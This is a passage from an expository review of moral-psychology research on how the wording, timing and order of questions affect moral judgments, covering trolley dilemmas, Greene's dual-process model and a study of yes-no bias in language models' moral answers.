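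In another experiment, a runner called Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on his rival Smith's salad, wrongly believing that Smith is fatally allergic to them. In one version Smith is unharmed, and in the other he dies because the salad happened to contain hazelnuts, which he was allergic to. Brown's action and intention were the same in both, but 34.5% of people gave him no prison time when Smith died, compared with 19.5% when Smith was unharmed. In a second sample, the figures were 45% and 16%. Cushman thinks the death made people look for its cause, and that finding the hazelnuts stopped some of them from considering what Brown had intended. The vignette printed in the paper mistakenly says that Brown was allergic to hazelnuts, which may have confused some participants if they saw the same text.

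O'Hara's study included a similar test and found no difference between "wrong" and "blameworthy". Its participants judged a driver who killed a pedestrian, one who missed a pedestrian and one who drove when no pedestrian was there. But they saw all three cases one after another, which made it obvious that the drivers differed only in luck. Cushman's participants never saw the same story with another outcome, so they had less reason to make their answers consistent. His result is probably a better guide to surveys in which people judge each case only once. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal cite Cushman's result in support of their conclusion, but they reverse it, saying that outcomes matter more for wrongness than for blame.

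### Acceptable acts and acts people would do

Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 240 students about sacrificing one person to benefit several others. After each dilemma, students said whether the sacrifice was acceptable and then whether they would do it. On average, they called it acceptable 43% of the time and said they would do it 51% of the time, so some students must have said they would do things they had just called unacceptable.

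The results for particular versions of the dilemmas count against the idea that people just find it easier to say yes to "Would you?" than to "Is it acceptable?". If that were the explanation, a researcher could subtract eight points and treat the two questions as equivalent.

| Version | Acceptable | Would do it |
|---|---|---|
| The victim is a close relative | 38% | 30% |
| The victim is a stranger | 50% | 58% |
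| The victim is a stranger and the sacrifice saves fewer than four people | 35% | 47% |

When the victim was a parent, sibling or child, students were less likely to say they would make the sacrifice than to call it acceptable. Students found the sacrifices in the first and last rows about equally acceptable, but their willingness to make them differed by 17 points. Each row comes from a different group of 30 students, but the gap is more than three times its standard error. So willingness must depend on something besides acceptability, such as what it would be like to live with having killed your own mother.

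### What people say they would do and what they do

"Would you do it?" asks people to predict their own behaviour. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared such predictions with what people chose when the consequences seemed real. Students came to a laboratory one at a time and saw a machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five would receive a very painful shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock.

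Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% didn't press the button. Of another 83 students who read a description of the experiment, 34% said they wouldn't press it. The students in the laboratory weren't sure the danger was real, however. When asked afterwards how certain they had been that no shocks would be given, they averaged 55%. Only 12 had been completely certain, and leaving them out didn't change the results. Most felt very uncomfortable, so they were at least taking the possibility of shocks seriously.

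All the students had also rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone in each of ten hypothetical dilemmas. These ratings predicted what students said they would do about the mice, but didn't significantly predict what students in the laboratory did. Bostyn and his co-authors concluded that answers to hypothetical dilemmas do little to predict actual behaviour.

Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt objected that the researchers hadn't shown a difference between the two groups. A one-point increase in the ratings multiplied the odds of saying yes to the button by 2.14, and the odds of actually pressing it by 1.35. Using the standard errors implied by the published results, the difference is

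ln(2.14/1.35) / √(0.35² + 0.36²) ≈ 0.9

standard errors, well short of the two or so that researchers usually require. In a reply, Bostyn (2019) accepted that the study was too small to settle the matter. Timing may also explain some of the difference. The students who made a hypothetical choice had just rated the dilemmas, while the others had rated them a week or two earlier, so only the first group could easily match their choice to their ratings.

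A later preprint, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, tested this with real shocks to people. An earlier version, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, describes 438 participants who could either let two of the researchers' accomplices receive a painful shock or give it to a third instead. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. Participants faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to share the pain more fairly, a reason that doesn't arise in a single hypothetical question because there is no earlier victim.

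Evans and Brandt's objection also applies to some other evidence that judgments and choices differ. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to make sacrifices, but their traits didn't significantly predict whether they called the sacrifices acceptable. These results suggest a difference, but establishing it requires a direct test of whether the traits affected one answer more than the other.

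### Yes and no from language models

Small changes in wording also affect how language models answer moral questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas. The models should give opposite answers to "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?"

Let *p*₊ be how often a model supports the sacrifice when "yes" expresses support, and *p*₋ how often it does so when "no" expresses support. Huang calculates

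*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 and *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

where *z* estimates the model's stance and *b* its pull towards "yes". Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" 70% of the time and no to "Do you oppose?" 30% of the time. Then *z* is 0 and *b* is 0.4. The first question alone would suggest that the model supports the sacrifice, and the second that it opposes it, but the model has no overall leaning.

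The value of *b* doesn't show what causes the pull. A model may be pulled towards the word "yes", towards the option listed first, or towards agreeing with the question. Huang separated these by reversing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a *b* of −0.91, close to the largest possible pull towards "no". The word accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna had a *b* of only −0.08 with its reasoning off, but with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards agreeing with what the question proposed. A pull away from the word "yes" had presumably hidden this.

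The models were more consistent when they rated each course of action on a numerical scale. Huang varied the scale's range and direction and the wording of the question, and each model's estimated stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1. He also let models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it. These stances correlated strongly with the numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). This is good evidence that the ratings and free answers measure the same thing, at least for well-known dilemmas that the models may have seen in training. But Huang compared "approve" with "oppose", not "wrong" with "blameworthy", so his results don't show whether models distinguish wrongness from blame as people do.

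### Which words can replace each other

Researchers can use "wrong" and "inappropriate" interchangeably to rank serious offences, but not to compare serious offences with bad manners. Cushman's results suggest that "wrong" and "forbidden" are interchangeable in studies of intention, though not when only some of the acts are legal. Researchers shouldn't replace "wrong" with "blameworthy" if the outcomes differ, or "permissible" with "should" if people may think the act is optional. "Would you do it?" can't replace "Is it acceptable?", because the gap between the answers depends on who gets hurt. Neither question can replace observing what people do.

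Even safe substitutes can be a problem for a pollster who wants to know how many people condemn an act. If 48% call it forbidden and 53% call it wrong, the choice of word determines whether a majority condemns it. A researcher combining studies that used different words can randomly assign each word to half of a new sample and have everyone judge the same vignettes. She can correct for the gap between the words if it is about the same for every vignette, but if it varies, she should analyse the two sets of answers separately.

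## Time pressure and forced reflection

A researcher who asks Marta whether pushing the man is wrong, forbidden or blameworthy may still not know whether she is reporting her recoil or her conclusion. Psychologists have tried to separate the two by controlling how much people can think before they answer. Reasoning takes time and attention, so people with little of either should have to rely on their first reaction. This fits Stich and Tobia's definition of an intuition as an almost immediate answer.

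*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) describes the usual methods for limiting or encouraging reflection. Researchers can set a deadline or make people wait before answering. They can impose mental load with a second task, such as remembering a string of digits while judging the case. They can also tire people out beforehand, for instance by keeping them awake, or encourage reflection with instructions or puzzles. Most of these studies compare different groups of people, and random assignment lets researchers attribute a reliable difference between the groups to the treatment. Timing people who answer at their own pace gives weaker evidence, because slow answerers may differ from quick ones in other ways.

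### Greene's dual-process model

Many of these experiments test the *dual-process model*, which Greene and his collaborators developed to explain answers to trolley problems. In this model, automatic emotional responses drive characteristically *deontological* judgments, such as disapproving of killing one person to save several, while controlled thinking drives characteristically *utilitarian* judgments, such as approving of the killing. Deontological judgments are easiest to justify by appealing to rights and duties, and utilitarian ones by weighing costs against benefits.

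The thought of pushing a man off a bridge provokes a strong emotional reaction, which few people override. Diverting a trolley provokes a weak reaction or none, so more people accept the sacrifice. If overriding the reaction takes time, people under time pressure should more often refuse to push the man, but their judgments about diverting the trolley should change little.

A simple version of the model shows why. If a share *a* of people feel the alarm, a fraction *r* of them override it, and everyone else accepts the sacrifice, the share who accept is

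(1 − *a*) + *ar*

Suppose 90% of people feel the alarm about the footbridge and 20% feel it about the switch. If a deadline cuts *r* from 30% to 10%, acceptance falls from 37% to 19% for the footbridge, but only from 86% to 82% for the switch. These numbers are invented, but any version of the model in which overriding is slow predicts a larger fall where the alarm is more common.

### The early experiments

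Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, gave 82 students dilemmas like the footbridge. Under load, the students also watched digits scroll across the screen and pressed a key whenever they saw a 5. Load slowed utilitarian answers by about 0.75 seconds and had no effect on the speed of deontological ones. But it didn't make utilitarian answers less common, so the study found no evidence that load changes the answers a survey records. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the model, quotes the original prediction as "increased RT and/or decreased frequency", where RT is response time, so either result would have confirmed it.

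In *Time and moral judgment* (2011), Suter and Hertwig reported the first clear change in people's answers. They asked 67 psychology students in Basel whether it was morally right to sacrifice someone in each of ten dilemmas. Half had at most eight seconds to answer, and the others had to deliberate for three minutes. In the three dilemmas where someone had to harm a victim directly as a means of saving others, 52% of the hurried answers were "no", compared with 31% of the slow ones. The deadline made no significant difference to the other seven dilemmas. In a second experiment, 80 students answered at their own pace, but Suter and Hertwig told half to be quick and intuitive and the rest to deliberate. The figures were similar, at 50% and 32%.

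These results fit the model well, but neither experiment shows what people did with the extra time. In both, students had already spent almost half a minute reading each dilemma before the question appeared, so even the hurried ones could have started reasoning. Suter and Hertwig also had 34 other students spend three minutes on a distracting task and then answer intuitively. Only 31% of their answers were "no", the same share as in the group that deliberated. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought had controlled the first reaction, but the reaction may also have just worn off. Either way, people apparently didn't need three minutes of conscious reasoning to give the answers that the model attributes to it.

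Joseph Paxton, Lyle Ungar and Greene tried to encourage reflection instead of preventing it. In their 2012 study, some participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, before judging dilemmas. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Among 92 people recruited online, those who did the puzzles first gave more utilitarian answers than a control group.

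The puzzles may have made people more reflective, but they might also have got them thinking about arithmetic, which favours counting lives, or taught them to distrust the obvious answer. A fairer comparison would give the control group puzzles with numbers but no tempting wrong answer.

### Three countries and 1,400 people

These samples were small, and a much larger study didn't confirm the pattern. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Both groups judged whether the sacrifice was morally right, as in Basel. The table shows how often people in the two studies said it was.

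| Study and dilemma | Hurried answers | Delayed or deliberate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig, direct harm, deadline | 48% | 69% |
| Suter and Hertwig, direct harm, instructions | 50% | 68% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, throwing an injured person from a lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, switch | 66% | 59% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, diverting fumes in a hospital | 59% | 55% |

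More people thought it was right to push the man off the footbridge when they were under time pressure, the opposite of what the model predicts. Across all four dilemmas, people supported the sacrifice 48.6% of the time when hurried and 45.3% when made to wait. The published *p*-value of 0.103 implies a standard error of about two percentage points for this difference, so the data fit anything from a one-point fall under pressure to a seven-point rise. A fall in this average as large as the one in Basel is very unlikely.

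The 35 seconds included reading time. The students in Basel took 27 to 29 seconds to read a dilemma, so the deadline was probably tight, but some people may have skimmed the story and had more time to think. To check that deadlines encourage intuitive answers, Tinghög and colleagues used a puzzle about jellybeans in a separate session. Hurried people gave the tempting wrong answer more often (34% compared with 18%). However, they had seven seconds for that puzzle, so the check doesn't show that a 35-second limit prevented reasoning about trolley dilemmas.

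Another 311 Swedish students judged the dilemmas with or without mental strain. In one group, the strained students first watched a video while ignoring words on the screen, and in another they also had to remember seven digits while answering. The strained students supported the sacrifice 46% of the time and the others 51%. The difference was in the predicted direction but not significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a fall of as much as ten points. This experiment is therefore much weaker evidence against the model than the one with deadlines.

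### Pooling the experiments

Rehren combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants, including all those above. He measured effects in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). A positive effect means that thinking more made people more utilitarian or thinking less made them less so. The average was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 (*p* = 0.057). If half of hurried people accept a sacrifice, an effect of 0.06 means that 52% or 53% of unhurried people do, and an effect of 0.12 means that about 55% do.

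Even this average may be too high. Published small studies with results against the model were rarer than one would expect by chance, which suggests that some were never published. One correction for the missing studies reduced the average to −0.02, and another reduced it to −0.11, although the second method is known to overcorrect. *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks Do Not Interfere* (Houston, 2010), a master's thesis, illustrates the problem. It reported a null result from four online experiments with 686 people in total, more than eight times as many as the load study it followed up.

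The average was 0.03 even when Rehren used only dilemmas like the footbridge, and left out those without direct harm, for which defenders of the model could say no difference should be expected. They could also say that the treatments often failed to change how much people thought. Studies that confirmed such a change had a higher average, 0.11, which is significantly above zero. But it isn't significantly different from the average for the other studies, and this was one of many subgroups that Rehren examined. European samples and student samples had even higher averages, at 0.15 each, though he knows of no account of the model that predicts such differences. None of the four methods had a significant effect on its own, including inducing reflection, for which the data covered Paxton's experiments and a replication attempt with 298 people.

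The individual results varied more than chance would explain, so a small average could hide real effects in opposite directions. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reviews experiments in which time pressure made people less utilitarian, more utilitarian or neither. In some, the effect depended on whether the sacrifice saved five people or 500. The paper also found that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. Reflection doesn't have to favour the sacrifice, because a person with time to think can remember why it is wrong to use someone's body to stop a trolley.

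### Why rare answers are slow

Greene's model also drew support from the finding that people who accept pushing the man take longer to answer than people who refuse. Burcu Gürçay and Jonathan Baron prefer a simpler explanation, in which the two answers compete from the start and people are slow when both are about equally attractive. They think accepting the push takes longer because it is unusual, so the people who accept it are mostly those who found the decision hard.

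In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 60 are firmly against pushing and answer in 5 seconds. The other 40 are torn, take 9 seconds, and split evenly. The 80 refusals then take 6 seconds on average and the 20 acceptances take 9, although nobody overrode a first reaction. If instead 30 people were firmly on each side and 40 were torn, both answers would average 6.6 seconds.

The two explanations make different predictions about dilemmas that divide people evenly. If utilitarian answers require an extra step, they should be slower in these dilemmas too. According to Tinghög and colleagues, Baron and his co-authors found no difference in speed when people were equally likely to give either answer, and a later analysis of 26 experiments found that response time didn't reliably predict which answer people gave. These results are strong evidence against treating a slow answer as a sign of reasoning.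 They also fit the kidney studies, in which people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, whichever patient they usually chose.

### Two answers from the same person

Comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one doesn't show what anyone in the unhurried group would have answered at first. In *The intuitive greater good* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys used a *two-response method* to find out. Participants first answered a dilemma against a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots. They then saw the dilemma again and gave a final answer with no time limit.

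In over 70% of the cases in which people accepted the sacrifice after deliberating, they had already accepted it in their first answer. If people had to correct an initial refusal to accept a sacrifice, they would have refused at first. Marta, who first recoils from the push and then decides it is permissible, may therefore be unusual among people who share her verdict.

Guessing could account for some of these early acceptances. Suppose that a share *s* of those who finally accept were inclined to do so immediately, and all the others guessed at random the first time. The share whose two answers match would be

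*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

For this to equal 70%, *s* would have to be 40%. If nobody guessed, *s* would be 70%. So even if many people were guessing, a large minority of the eventual utilitarians needed no deliberation to reach their answer. Another weakness of the method is that people may stick to their first answer to appear consistent. Comparing their final answers with those of a group that answers only once, without a deadline, would show whether this affects the totals.

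Someone who quickly answers that pushing is permissible may still have recoiled from it. She may have felt drawn to both answers at once, as Knobe expects, and given the one that drew her more strongly. Bago and De Neys's result counts against the idea that accepting the sacrifice requires slow correction, but not against the idea that people react emotionally to pushing.

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, later criticised such models in general, including those of logical reasoning and generosity. Greene replied in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), where he called the case compelling for sacrificial dilemmas. He still holds, mainly because of studies of people with brain lesions, that two distinct processes produce conflicting emotional and rational responses. He now thinks the theory "gets much right, but needs revision". His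 account no longer requires the emotional response to come first, so researchers can't isolate it just by hurrying people.

### From a fast answer to a seeming

Whether or not Greene's theory is correct, a survey researcher might use a deadline to collect first impressions, but a quick answer may not record a first impression of the case. Someone who runs out of time may tick a box at random, or may have skimmed the case and missed that pushing the large man would kill him. Someone who spent a university term arguing about the footbridge case can give a considered verdict in two seconds.

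The results from the three-country study allow a rough test of whether hurried people were guessing. If 29% of them had answered the footbridge question at random and the rest had answered like the delayed group, support for pushing would have risen from 15% to 25%, which matches the observed rise. But the same amount of guessing would have lowered support for pulling the switch from 59% to about 56%, and it rose to 66%. Guessing could therefore explain the surprising footbridge result, but not the increase in support for pulling the switch.

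Misreading is harder to rule out because it can shift answers in either direction. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, participants could punish other players in a game where each player chose whether to cooperate. Under time pressure, they punished less for moral purposes and were more inclined to punish regardless of what had happened in the game. This seems to reflect less attention to the facts, not a purer moral reaction.

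Deadlines can also bias the results by removing people. Imagine 100 respondents, of whom 60 think pushing is wrong and 40 think it permissible. If ten of those 40 miss the deadline and the researcher drops them, 60 of the remaining 90 answer "wrong". The share has risen from 60% to 67% without anyone changing their answer. In general, if a fraction *m* of people miss the deadline and a share *q* of them would have answered "wrong", the recorded share is

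(*p* − *mq*)/(1 − *m*)

where *p* is the share in the whole sample. The result is unbiased only if those who miss the deadline have the same opinions as everyone else. If Greene's original model were true, they wouldn't, because the people who needed more time would be disproportionately those overriding their first reaction.

This bias probably didn't matter much in the two experiments with deadlines. In Basel, only three people missed an answer, and each missed one. The percentages in the three-country study imply that about 20 of the 543 hurried people gave no answer to the footbridge question. Support for pushing would be 24% if all 20 had refused and 28% if all 20 had accepted, well above the 15% in the delayed group either way. A stricter deadline could leave far more questions unanswered, so researchers should report how many people missed it and calculate this range.

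A better way to collect seemings is to ask participants whether pushing strikes them as wrong, whatever they conclude about it. A researcher could separately check that they understood the story and hadn't seen it before. A deadline could still help prevent long deliberation, but participants would know from the question what to report.

### Trying to produce more considered answers

If hurrying people doesn't reliably reveal their first impressions, slowing them down may not produce the considered verdicts that Kauppinen wanted either. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested whether reflection changes answers to four well-known cases in philosophy and brings them closer to the view most philosophers hold. They tried four ways of encouraging it:

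- making people wait 40 to 60 seconds, about twice as long as they needed to read the case
- promising double pay for the right answer
- telling people that they would have to explain their answer in detail
- giving them a mathematical puzzle first

In one case, a student called Kate has learned the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, goes blank in the exam and writes the correct year without much conviction. In the control group, more than 80% of those asked whether Kate knew the answer said yes, compared with only about 30% of those asked whether she believed it. Most philosophers think knowing something requires believing it. None of the four methods significantly changed either figure. The other cases concerned a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, a film executive who doesn't care whether a policy makes his films better or worse, and what a name refers to.

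Across five experiments with about 1,800 people, Kneer and colleagues made 18 comparisons with a control group and report that two showed a difference, both away from the philosophers' view. But their test of one of these gives a *p*-value of 0.15, which isn't significant. The other, the effect of extra pay on the clock case, has a *p*-value of 0.004. If no method had any effect, the chance of at least one result that extreme in 18 comparisons would still be about 7%, and an earlier experiment with the same case found no such difference. The safest conclusion is that none of the methods had a detectable effect. People who chose to take longer didn't answer differently either.

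The experiments could detect medium-sized effects but might have missed small ones. Kneer and colleagues also excluded 626 people, about a quarter of the total, for reasons such as failing attention or comprehension checks. This was reasonable, but the remaining control groups may already have been thinking quite carefully, which would leave less room for the treatments to make a difference. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) tried stronger treatments on cases like the film executive's, including showing people the good and bad versions together and explaining the effect to them. The paper argues against the view that people's different answers to the two versions are mistakes.

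None of these four cases involves judging whether an act is wrong, so the evidence for moral questions comes mainly from the sacrificial dilemmas. Both sets of results make it hard to dismiss a survey merely because respondents answered quickly. If a minute's delay leaves the totals almost unchanged, the quick totals are a fair guide to what people would say after a minute. An individual's answer may still change in that minute, since switches in opposite directions would cancel out in the totals.

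Kauppinen can reply that waiting a minute is not a dialogue. Kneer and colleagues accept that they tested only "thin" reflection, which takes attention and effort, and not "thick" reflection, which involves questions, objections and alternative interpretations. They answer that the demand for considered judgments sounds reasonable because everyone agrees that careful answers are better than careless ones, and that this agreement doesn't justify demanding something much more elaborate. Their answer puts the burden on Kauppinen to show that dialogue would make a difference, but it doesn't rule out that dialogue would. A forced delay may only give people more time with the same paragraph, without the new facts and arguments they would get from a weekend of deliberation.

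De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticises the assumption that an answer must be correct because someone deliberated to reach it. Researchers know the right answers to the jellybeans and bat-and-ball problems, so they can check whether deliberation helps. For the footbridge dilemma, they can report that people who waited were less willing to push the man, but they would need a moral argument to call that an improvement.

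## The order and context of moral questions

Most moral surveys, including the experiments on time pressure, give each person several cases in a row. A respondent may judge a lifeboat case and a runaway trolley case before she reaches the footbridge case, and those earlier judgments may influence her answer. Researchers call this an *order effect*: people answer the same question differently depending on which questions they answered before it.

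Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested for order effects by giving people sets of dilemmas in opposite orders. One set asked whether to divert the trolley in the switch case, whether to scan a healthy person's brain, which would kill him but save five dying people, and whether to cut up a healthy person for his organs. Average agreement with diverting the trolley, on a scale from −5 to +5, was 2.9 when that case came first and 1.5 when it came last. Agreement with the other two acts hardly changed.

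Those averages come from a reanalysis by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*. Petrinovich and O'Neill had tested each set as a whole and reported that order mattered in only one of the three, the set made up entirely of trolley cases. Wiegmann and his co-authors compared the cases one at a time and found significant changes in four of eleven, with at least one in each set. Eleven comparisons will sometimes produce a significant difference by chance, but four would be very unusual. In all four cases, people found the act less acceptable when it followed one they condemned.

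A 2008 experiment by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues, which Wiegmann and colleagues also review, used only the switch and footbridge cases. When the switch case came first, 94% of people found diverting the trolley acceptable, compared with 78% when it followed the footbridge case. The share who found pushing the man acceptable was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

Wiegmann and his co-authors concluded that order affects only acts that people normally accept, and only when they have just judged an act they condemn. Their experiment, with three intermediate cases between the push and the switch, largely confirmed this. Nearly half of Lanteri's participants accepted the push, so a lack of room for its ratings to fall can't fully explain why order doesn't affect them.

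The order of cases may also have shaped philosophers' judgments. In Thomson's loop case, the side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if the body of the person on the side track didn't stop it. Philosophers widely accept diverting the trolley here. Michael Otsuka has wondered whether this is because they first encountered the loop alongside the ordinary switch case. When he showed students the footbridge and then a similar looping case, most of those who raised their hands thought diverting the trolley was impermissible. A show of hands is weak evidence, but Liao and three colleagues found in a 2012 experiment that people's answers about the loop case depend on which case they read just before it.

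### Professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of cases influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced two comparison groups, though philosophers familiar with such cases might be expected to resist the effect. The study used trolley cases, pairs of cases that differ only in luck, and pairs that contrast causing harm with allowing it.

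*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), by the same researchers, surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the switch case and another case in which someone either pushed a man in front of a runaway boxcar or pulled a lever to drop him in front of it. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad.

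| Case | Average when rated first | Average when rated second |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Dropping the man | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Diverting the boxcar | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The rating for diverting the boxcar moved from the good side of the scale to just past neutral. Ratings for the other two acts also moved, towards leniency, so Wiegmann and his co-authors' claim that condemned acts are unaffected is too strong. But the rating for the switch case moved by a full point, and the rating for the push moved by only 0.3.

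Order affected philosophers no less than the other participants, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small advantage for philosophers. Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. This group took about twice as long as the rest, but order affected them just as much. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these very cases or said they already had a stable opinion.

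Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. With only 99 specialists, the difference between these shifts could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06), so the study doesn't show that specialists are more affected by order. But it counts against Kauppinen's suggestion that philosophers can skip the interviews because they have years of practice with their concepts.

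### Why the switch moves more than the push

In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a blog post about the earlier study, Schwitzgebel says that people who start with the push call it bad and then rate the switch as similarly bad. He says that people who start with the switch accept it but then reject the push, despite the resemblance between the two cases.

Wiegmann and colleagues call this *transfer* of a judgment from one case to the next. They expect it mainly when the first judgment is strongly negative, people would normally judge the next act positively, and the two cases seem similar in morally relevant ways. Lanteri's figures allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. If everyone who rejects the switch when it comes first would also reject the push, then about 47 people in 100 would ordinarily reject the push but accept the switch. Acceptance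 of the switch fell by 16 points, so about one in three of those people must have carried their disapproval over.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) propose that the asymmetry arises because an earlier case highlights part of the causal structure of a later one. When you divert a trolley, the same act leads separately to five people living and to one person dying. Someone who has just thought about a man's death on the footbridge may pay more attention to the death on the side track. Thinking about the rescue at the switch wouldn't make the push seem more acceptable in the same way, because pushing the man saves the five only through his death.

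*Sacrificing objects instead of persons* reports that symmetric effects, in which each act influences judgments of the other, also occur and that nobody can yet explain them. A theory built to explain one-way effects has trouble with them.

### Whether the sequence changes the question

The order of cases can change people's answers by changing the question they are answering, though Schwitzgebel and Cushman treat order as a source of bias. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg (2008) found an order effect in judgments about Charles, the man whose rewired brain always estimates the temperature correctly. Some participants first read about Dave, who has a "special feeling" about a coin, an obvious case of not knowing. Others first read about Karen, a chemistry professor who learns from a leading journal that two floor cleaners make a poisonous gas when mixed, an obvious case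 of knowing. Participants were slightly more inclined to agree that Charles knows the temperature after reading about Dave, and slightly less inclined after reading about Karen. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg concluded that intuitions about Charles are unstable.

Cullen thinks that the intuitions may have been stable. On this account, participants assumed the researchers knew that Dave's guess wasn't knowledge, so they wondered why anyone had asked. When they then read about Charles, they concluded that the researchers wanted a comparison. Charles has a better claim to knowledge than Dave and a worse one than Karen, and participants' answers reflected this. Reading about Dave first changed what the question about Charles meant, much as a question about jelly beans changes the meaning of a later one about junk food.

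If so, telling people not to compare the cases should remove the effect. Cullen approached people at two Melbourne cafés, said he was testing two questions, one of which might go into a later survey, and told them to consider each independently. They rated their agreement that Charles knows on a five-point scale. The 26 people who read about Dave first averaged 2.58, and the 24 who read about Charles first averaged 2.5.

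Cullen rightly calls this preliminary. Given his confidence intervals, reading about Dave could have lowered the average by about half a point or raised it by 0.7, so the test couldn't rule out a small effect like the one Swain and her co-authors found. He also didn't give his café participants the original instructions, so we don't know whether the effect would have appeared without his new instructions. And an instruction to consider each case independently might work by helping people resist a real influence on their judgment, in which case the intuitions would be unstable after all.

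The trolley results are harder for Cullen to explain. If people took the second question as a request for a comparison, they should rate flipping the switch as more acceptable after the push question, since most people think it is the more acceptable act, but they rate it as less acceptable. A defender could say that two similar stories seem like a test of consistency, so people try to give matching answers. But Cullen also argues that philosophers differ from ordinary respondents because they know what thought experiments are for, and philosophers show the trolley effect just as strongly.

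In other cases, though, comparison can change moral answers. Sager's *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants. When people judged two acts separately, they rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. When they judged both acts together, the ranking reversed. This may be because the number of people saved is easier to appreciate next to another number. Both rankings may accurately reflect what people think, but a researcher who collected only one would be wrong about how people answer the other question.

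### Whether it can be rational to change an answer

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood defend respondents in a different way. They point out that people are supposed to revise their opinions as they learn, and that judging one case can teach you something relevant to the next. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 25% chance that killing one person to save others is always wrong. If it is, she is 95% sure to recoil from the push, and if it isn't, she is 50% likely to recoil anyway. Once she has recoiled, her confidence in the principle should rise to

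(0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 39%

She should then be less sure that diverting the trolley is permissible than someone who hasn't yet considered the push and so has no such reason for doubt.

This could explain why the switch case gets different ratings when it comes first and when it comes second, because people who rate it second have already considered another case. It couldn't explain a difference that remained after everyone had considered both cases. A good test would therefore let participants revise both ratings at the end. If they were updating sensibly, the two groups' ratings should end up close together.

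After participants had seen every case, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them about the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would justify accepting the switch but not the push. In their first study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it if the switch had come first, but only 46% did if the push had come first. When the order of the luck cases also encouraged people to judge paired cases differently, 70% endorsed it, compared with 28% when both orders encouraged equal judgments. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that philosophers chose principles to justify verdicts that the order had already influenced.

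That effect, which would be strong evidence against rational updating, didn't replicate. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing it second. The confidence interval excludes an effect in the original direction as large as the first study's 16 points. The second study had no luck cases and asked about disasters just before the question about the doctrine, so both results may be right. Until somebody repeats the first study, the order effects on the cases themselves may still be partly a reasonable response to new considerations.

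### How many judgments depend on order

Even if every order effect is a bias, most moral judgments could still be reliable. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that *framing effects*, in which morally irrelevant changes in presentation alter people's judgments, make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that we need to know how likely a judgment is to depend on such an effect, not just that these effects exist.

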